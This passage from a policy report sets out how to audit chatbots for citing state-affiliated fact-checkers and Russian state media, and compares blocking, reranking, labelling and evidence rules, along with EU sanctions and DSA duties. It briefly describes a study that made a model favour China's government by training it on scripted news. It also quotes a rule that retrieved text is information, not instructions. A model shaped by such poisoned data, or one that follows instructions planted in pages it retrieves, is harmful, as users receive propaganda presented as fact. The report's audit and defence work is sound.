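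An auditor cannot measure the effect of retrieval by subtracting the search-off error rate from the search-on rate, because what a model has learned also affects which queries it writes and which pages it relies on. The model may also answer some questions in the search-on runs without searching. The auditor should therefore require a search where the system allows it, and otherwise record which answers used one.

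### What an outsider can do

An outsider without access to the logs or training data can still run a version of the removal test. OpenAI's developer interface accepts a list of up to 100 blocked domains and can return every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. It also has a mode that uses only saved pages, which should reduce the effect of changes to the web between runs. According to OpenAI, leaving out the search tool turns search off, even if the prompt asks for a search.

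Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes similar controls for Claude. The response includes the queries and the addresses found, and the user can set a location. The filter accepts part of a site as well as a whole domain, so an auditor could block only the section of a news site that reprints fact-checks. But the page text comes back encrypted, so an outsider can't see exactly what the model received.

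An audit has a modest cost. Asking 200 questions in three languages, four times each, with and without the network, produces 4,800 answers. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and a simple factual question typically needs one to three, so the searches would cost between $48 and $144, plus the charge for processing text.

Outside auditors should check that the block worked. In the forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked sites appeared among OpenAI's listed sources in 13 of 213 tests, and in 5 to 65 on other runs. Another user couldn't reproduce the problem, and it hadn't come back when the developer reran the tests a few times. Auditors can search the returned addresses for blocked domains and rerun any query that returned one.

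These controls are part of the developer interfaces. Vykopal and colleagues tested the consumer products instead, using software that typed and clicked in a browser as a user would. An outsider could measure citation and endorsement rates that way and use the developer interface only for the removal test.

### What to publish

A developer's report should give readers enough to repeat the audit and to dispute it:

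- the questions in every language, and the date, location, model version and search settings
- the list of domains, with the evidence connecting each one to the network
- the answer key, with its primary evidence and the reviewers' affiliations and disagreements
- the full answers and links, the judge's instructions and how often people agreed with the judge
- for every rate, the number of questions, the number of independent groups of questions and the standard error, and for every comparison, the paired difference

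An audit should report rates for different types of question separately, because the overall rate can depend heavily on the mix. Martinez took published figures on how often three sets of search queries triggered an AI-generated answer and combined them using two different weightings. The overall rate was 39.7% with one and 70.5% with the other.

Developers should also publish what they filter. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, reports that the developers of a multilingual model excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because, they argue, Russian law suppresses other views on them. Since the policy is public, readers can disagree with it or ask whether the same reasoning should apply to other countries' censored media.

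If auditors publish every question, developers could tune later models to pass. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it gives researchers prompts on request. A better compromise is to publish most of the questions at once and hold back perhaps a fifth for the next round, then publish those too.

### How often to repeat it

NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different results, because companies update their models and new reporting appears. A reasonable schedule is a full audit before each major release or change to the search system, and at least every six months, plus a monthly run of about 30 questions to catch large changes. Most questions should stay the same so that the auditor can compare answers to the same question across audits, but some should be new because the network keeps publishing.

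The developer should decide beforehand how large a change in the rate to treat as negligible. If the limit is 3 percentage points and about 9% of answers differ between audits, as in the example above, the developer would need nearly 400 questions to show that the change was within the limit, even if both audits gave the same rate.

### Common failures

- Testing only falsehoods. This would miss a model that also rejects the network's accurate warnings about scams.
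- Testing only one country's network. If a model endorses 12% of a Russian network's false verdicts, it may do the same with Turkish, Indian or EU ones. The cause would then be deference to official-sounding sources in general, which a source-swap test could confirm, and blocking Russian sites would leave most of the problem in place.
- Using an affiliated answer key. An auditor who copied EUvsDisinfo's entries in early 2018 would have included the Dutch entries that it soon withdrew.
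- Counting a debunking citation as harm. An answer that links to the GFCN's article on Romania to show that its Eurobarometer figures are wrong is useful to the reader. A developer who trained a model to cite the network less often, without checking why it cited it, could lose such corrections.

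## What to do with a verdict from an affiliated fact-checker

If a removal test shows that a network makes a model's answers worse, the developer has five main ways to respond. The developer can combine them or use different ones for different subjects.

| Response | How it works | Main cost | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude from training | Drop the publisher's pages before training | The model learns less about what the sponsor claims | Copies on sites nobody has listed |
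| Block in search | Remove the publisher's pages from the results | Users lose its accurate statements too | Mirrors, reposts and new addresses |
| Lower its rank | Put other pages first | Users can't see that it happened | Publish where there are no other pages |
| State the affiliation | Name the sponsor beside the verdict | Links still send readers to the site | Hide the owner |
| Require independent evidence | Accept the verdict only if evidence from outside the sponsor supports it | More searches, and more answers of "nobody knows" | Set up sources that look independent |

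### Leaving a source out of training

No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on a particular fact-checker's articles with one trained without them. The case for excluding such articles from training data rests mostly on Waight and colleagues, who made a model more favourable to China's government by training it on scripted news. If adding such text has that effect, leaving it out should avoid some of the effect.

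A list of domains won't catch much of the text, though, because most of the copies in that study came from outside known government and news domains. Matching the text itself would catch more.

Excluding the GFCN's articles from training data may also make a model worse at recognising one when a search returns it. The network has published so little that excluding it would hardly change the training data. Exclusion makes more sense for material that hundreds of sites have copied.

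### Blocking in search, and NewsGuard's test

The most impressive result for blocking comes from NewsGuard, which sells the means to do it. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. Ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while a system that combined commercially available models with two NewsGuard datasets never repeated them.

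NewsGuard used one dataset, which rates 35,000 publishers, to exclude those that repeatedly publish false claims or take part in hostile governments' influence operations. The other dataset lists false claims, each with a rebuttal. When a question or answer matched a listed claim, the system gave the model the rebuttal.

The difference is unlikely to be luck. A system with a true failure rate of 20% would get through 30 independent prompts without a failure about once in 800 tries. However, 30 prompts can't rule out a true rate of nearly 10%.

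A bigger problem is that the filtered model seems to have been given the answers. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, said of the rebuttals, "That's the only data that our machine had". The test therefore shows that a model will use a correct rebuttal when it gets one, but not how well blocking works alone or how the system would handle a new false claim. NewsGuard also reports no results for accurate claims, so the system might reject some of those too. A better test would compare the model with no filter, each filter alone, and both together, on a mixture of accurate claims and false ones too new for the list.

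The Global Disinformation Index ran a small test that used a block list without rebuttals. The listed sites almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but Claude's agreement with the false or contested claims did not fall.

Republication is probably one reason. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, describes mirror sites that carry identical copies of Russian state media at unblocked addresses. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani site when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German. Blocking RT's own domains would not have caught the repost. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale.

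Governments that keep sanctions lists also have to keep adding republishers. In April 2026 the EU sanctioned Euromore, a site it accused of repeating Russian narratives for European readers, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts sanctions against two entities responsible for Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026). A developer can act faster than the EU by comparing the text of each retrieved page with known articles and blocking copies wherever they appear.

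### Whether to block at all

The main advantage of blocking is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Models sometimes identify a source as unreliable and use it anyway, but they can't repeat a page they never receive. Outsiders can also check a block list far more easily than a model's reasoning.

However, blocking a fact-checker removes its good pages along with its bad ones. After the February 2023 earthquakes, a chatbot that blocked Turkey's Center for Countering Disinformation would have missed an official denial that a dam had burst, just when people needed it. Blocking also makes it harder to answer questions about what a government claims. Someone who asks how Russia explains the killings in Bucha needs the Russian statement, preferably in Russia's own words, even though it is false.

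The other objection concerns who keeps the list. NewsGuard's filter removes publishers involved in "adversarial" foreign operations, and somebody has to decide which governments are adversaries. A filter drawn up in Washington would presumably let through the state-backed fact-checkers of India or the EU. List-keepers also make mistakes. A chatbot that had relied on EUvsDisinfo in early 2018 could have dropped three Dutch outlets from its answers, and its users could not have noticed. The dispute over NewsGuard's neutrality would matter much more if its ratings decided what a chatbot could retrieve.

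On balance, blocking suits sites that hide their owners or only republish other sites' material, because little is lost when the originals remain available. It is a poor default for a government fact-checker that operates openly. A developer who blocks one should publish the list of blocked sites with reasons, give publishers a way to appeal, and, where the law allows, lift the block when a user asks for that government's position.

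### Lowering the rank

Lowering a site's rank keeps its pages available for questions that need them, but there is little evidence that it helps. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's reranking kept few misleading documents out of the top results, and Zhu and colleagues found that a planted document's rank had little effect on research agents.

Lowering a page's rank also has no effect in a data void if there are no other pages to rank above it. In the case of Port Lesk's water, the council's rebuttal could rank below the *Lesk Courier*'s report only if that report existed and was in the search index. Reranking takes little work and is worth doing, but mainly for subjects with plenty of coverage.

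### Stating the affiliation

A developer can instead keep the verdict and name the fact-checker's sponsor. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots either blacklist Russian state sources or label them with their origin and ownership. In ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025), he argues that this is "not only an issue of removal" and that users need to understand the sources they are reading.

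Labels can help the model as well as the reader. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, models passed on far fewer misleading documents when they also received a critical note about the source.

A developer can't count on the model to add a label naming the sponsor. When Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets, three gave full summaries, sometimes after retrieving pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). It would be safer for the search system to look up each web address in a list of owners and attach the sponsor's name.

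A link to an affiliated fact-checker can send traffic to its site even when the chatbot labels the affiliation. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025 (*AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda*, 2026). The figure doesn't show what the chatbots told those visitors, some of whom may have asked for RT by name. A developer worried about traffic could have the chatbot name the source and link to an archived copy.

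### Requiring independent evidence

Under this rule, the system treats the verdict as another claim to check. It can use the evidence in the fact-check, but it accepts the conclusion only if something outside the sponsor's control supports it. If the fact-check says a flood photograph is old, a link to the original would be enough. The system would not accept a ministry's statement about its own conduct as support, however many sites reprinted it.

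Nobody seems to have tested the rule directly. The nearest evidence is the Stanford-led study mentioned earlier, whose best score was 0.90. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models could also answer that they didn't have enough information.

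Without web search or supplied articles, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with it and rarely cited a source. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the ones closest to the claim. Scores rose by an average of 233%.

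DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of the right information, not poor reasoning. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the six summaries that the system retrieved included the right one. A program that found that summary and copied its verdict would have scored extremely well without weighing any evidence. PolitiFact's verdicts were also the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with PolitiFact.

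If the curator were affiliated, the same design would measure how closely a model follows the sponsor. Suppose Port Lesk's council supplied the database, using articles from Lesk Facts. The site confirmed only two of the ten true accusations against the council, so a model that followed it would wrongly reject the other eight and still score very high for agreement with the database. A developer building a curated collection should therefore fill it with primary evidence, such as surveys, court records and test results, and either leave verdicts out or store them separately with the name of whoever reached them.

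The rule has a drawback when a government holds the only data, since the system will often have to answer that nobody outside the government can verify the claim. The system also has to group sites by owner, or an affiliated network could set up a second site to confirm the first.

### An answer that reports a disputed verdict

Suppose that the *Lesk Courier* based its story on tests of six taps in old houses, and that Lesk Facts rated the story false. A parent asks whether the water is safe for baby formula. A fair answer might be:

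> Lesk's tap water may not be safe to drink in older houses. The *Lesk Courier* found lead above the legal limit at six taps, too few to describe the whole town. Lesk Facts rated that report false, citing a year of readings from the treatment plant, all within the limit. The town council funds Lesk Facts and owns the waterworks. The plant's readings don't rule out lead at your tap, because lead usually gets in from the pipes after the water leaves the plant. Until you've had your tap tested, bottled water or a filter certified to remove lead is safer.

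The answer gives the council's evidence and explains why it doesn't settle the question. It mentions the funding because the council has a stake in the verdict, but it objects to the verdict because of where the samples came from. It applies the same scrutiny to the newspaper's evidence. Writing "Fact-checkers have debunked the lead story" would hide the sponsor, and writing "a propaganda site denies it" would dismiss a year of sound readings.

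When the facts are settled, this format would make a false verdict seem more credible than it is. An answer about Bucha should begin with the evidence that Russian troops killed civilians there. It can then report the Russian denial as a denial, if the user needs it.

### Whether EU sanctions bind chatbots

The EU bans "operators" from broadcasting content from listed outlets, including RT and Sputnik, or helping others to broadcast it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) interprets the ban as covering any kind of content passed on by any means, and applies it to search engines. The European Commission (2022) had already told platforms in an informal email that search providers were operators.

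In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case arising from a German prosecution of three people who had shown RT's German videos on their website (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)*, 2026). The site was free but had raised €60,000 in donations, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets operator in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026). The Court interpreted "operator" broadly, as anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content available to the public, whether or not they do it as a business. This interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the CJEU notes in its press release (2026).

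A company whose chatbot fetches an RT article and summarises it for a user in Germany seems to fall within that definition. But the Commission's guidance doesn't mention chatbots, even though Maristany de las Casas had asked for clarification nine months before the July update. The guidance does let media use extracts objectively to illustrate what the outlets say. The same principle could reasonably cover a chatbot that quotes one RT sentence to correct it, but not one that recites the day's RT headlines on request. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a model that learned a claim from RT in training and repeats it in its own words.

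ANO Dialog, the Russian organisation behind War on Fakes and the GFCN, is under a different measure, an asset freeze. Nobody in the EU may give it money or "economic resources". In the Commission's view, distributing a listed body's content can break this rule even if nobody pays, because the publicity helps the body earn money. That could apply to Lapsha Media, an ANO Dialog project. It is less clear whether it applies to the GFCN, which has other founders and denies being under sanctions. A developer with European users should get legal advice before linking to the GFCN.

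Enforcement is weak. According to *Defending Democracy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, national regulators have to apply the broadcasting ban. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) found sanctioned entities widely present on social media more than two years after the first bans. When Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced sanctioned material, and Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Its refusals show that compliance is technically possible, but Meta AI might still miss sanctioned material reposted on an Azerbaijani site.

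### The Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks the service poses to elections, fundamental rights and public security, among other things, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

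The law doesn't prescribe which sources a chatbot should trust. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. It adds that the assessment should also cover media pluralism, so a company that blocked too many outlets would have to explain that risk too. It is unclear how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching.

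Access to data may be the most useful part for auditors. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks, and other researchers will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That might let outsiders count how often a fact-checking network appears in ChatGPT's answers without asking thousands of questions themselves.

### China and the United States

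China regulates the choice of training sources directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical document issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, which became the basis for a later national standard, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Content that damages the country's image counts as harmful. A foreign newspaper that reports on abuses in Xinjiang could fail that test, while Xinhua's denial would pass. Developers elsewhere who build on Chinese models may inherit the effects of this filtering.

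American federal policy works mainly through purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limited agencies to buying language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It doesn't specify which sources developers should use, but neutrality could come to be judged by the sources a model cites. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left, even after they removed PolitiFact from the count. Nearly 99% of the cited sources were "generally credible" by NewsGuard's ratings, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The study doesn't establish whether the lean comes from the models, the search engine or the supply of reliable pages. A developer who added right-leaning sites just to balance the list might make the answers less accurate.

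The administration has also acted against people and companies that rate sources. Besides the Federal Trade Commission's measures against NewsGuard, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country in December 2025, including Clare Melford, a co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index. It accused them of pressing platforms to censor Americans. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Washington also accuses the EU of infringing free speech and treating American companies unfairly. A company that operates in both the EU and the United States could therefore face criticism in Brussels for citing RT and in Washington for using a list that excludes RT.

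### What developers say they do

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of these values, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

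The 2025 versions of the Model Spec were more specific. They told models to treat text from retrieved pages as information, not instructions, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. These rules probably survive in some form, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and judged the new one similar in philosophy and practice. Under the second rule, a GFCN verdict without evidence should get little space. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

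In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites and warns against false balance. A source familiar with the company told Nilsson-Julien that Claude should present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That advice is sensible for policy disputes but works poorly when one side denies a massacre. OpenAI told the same reporter that it has teams working to disrupt covert influence operations, and Mistral said it keeps investing in detection.

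These policies are mostly statements of intent, and the tests by Reporters Without Borders suggest that the companies fall short of them. The companies could make their policies easier to check by publishing the sites they block or label, with the reason for each, as TildeOpen's developers did in part for their training data.
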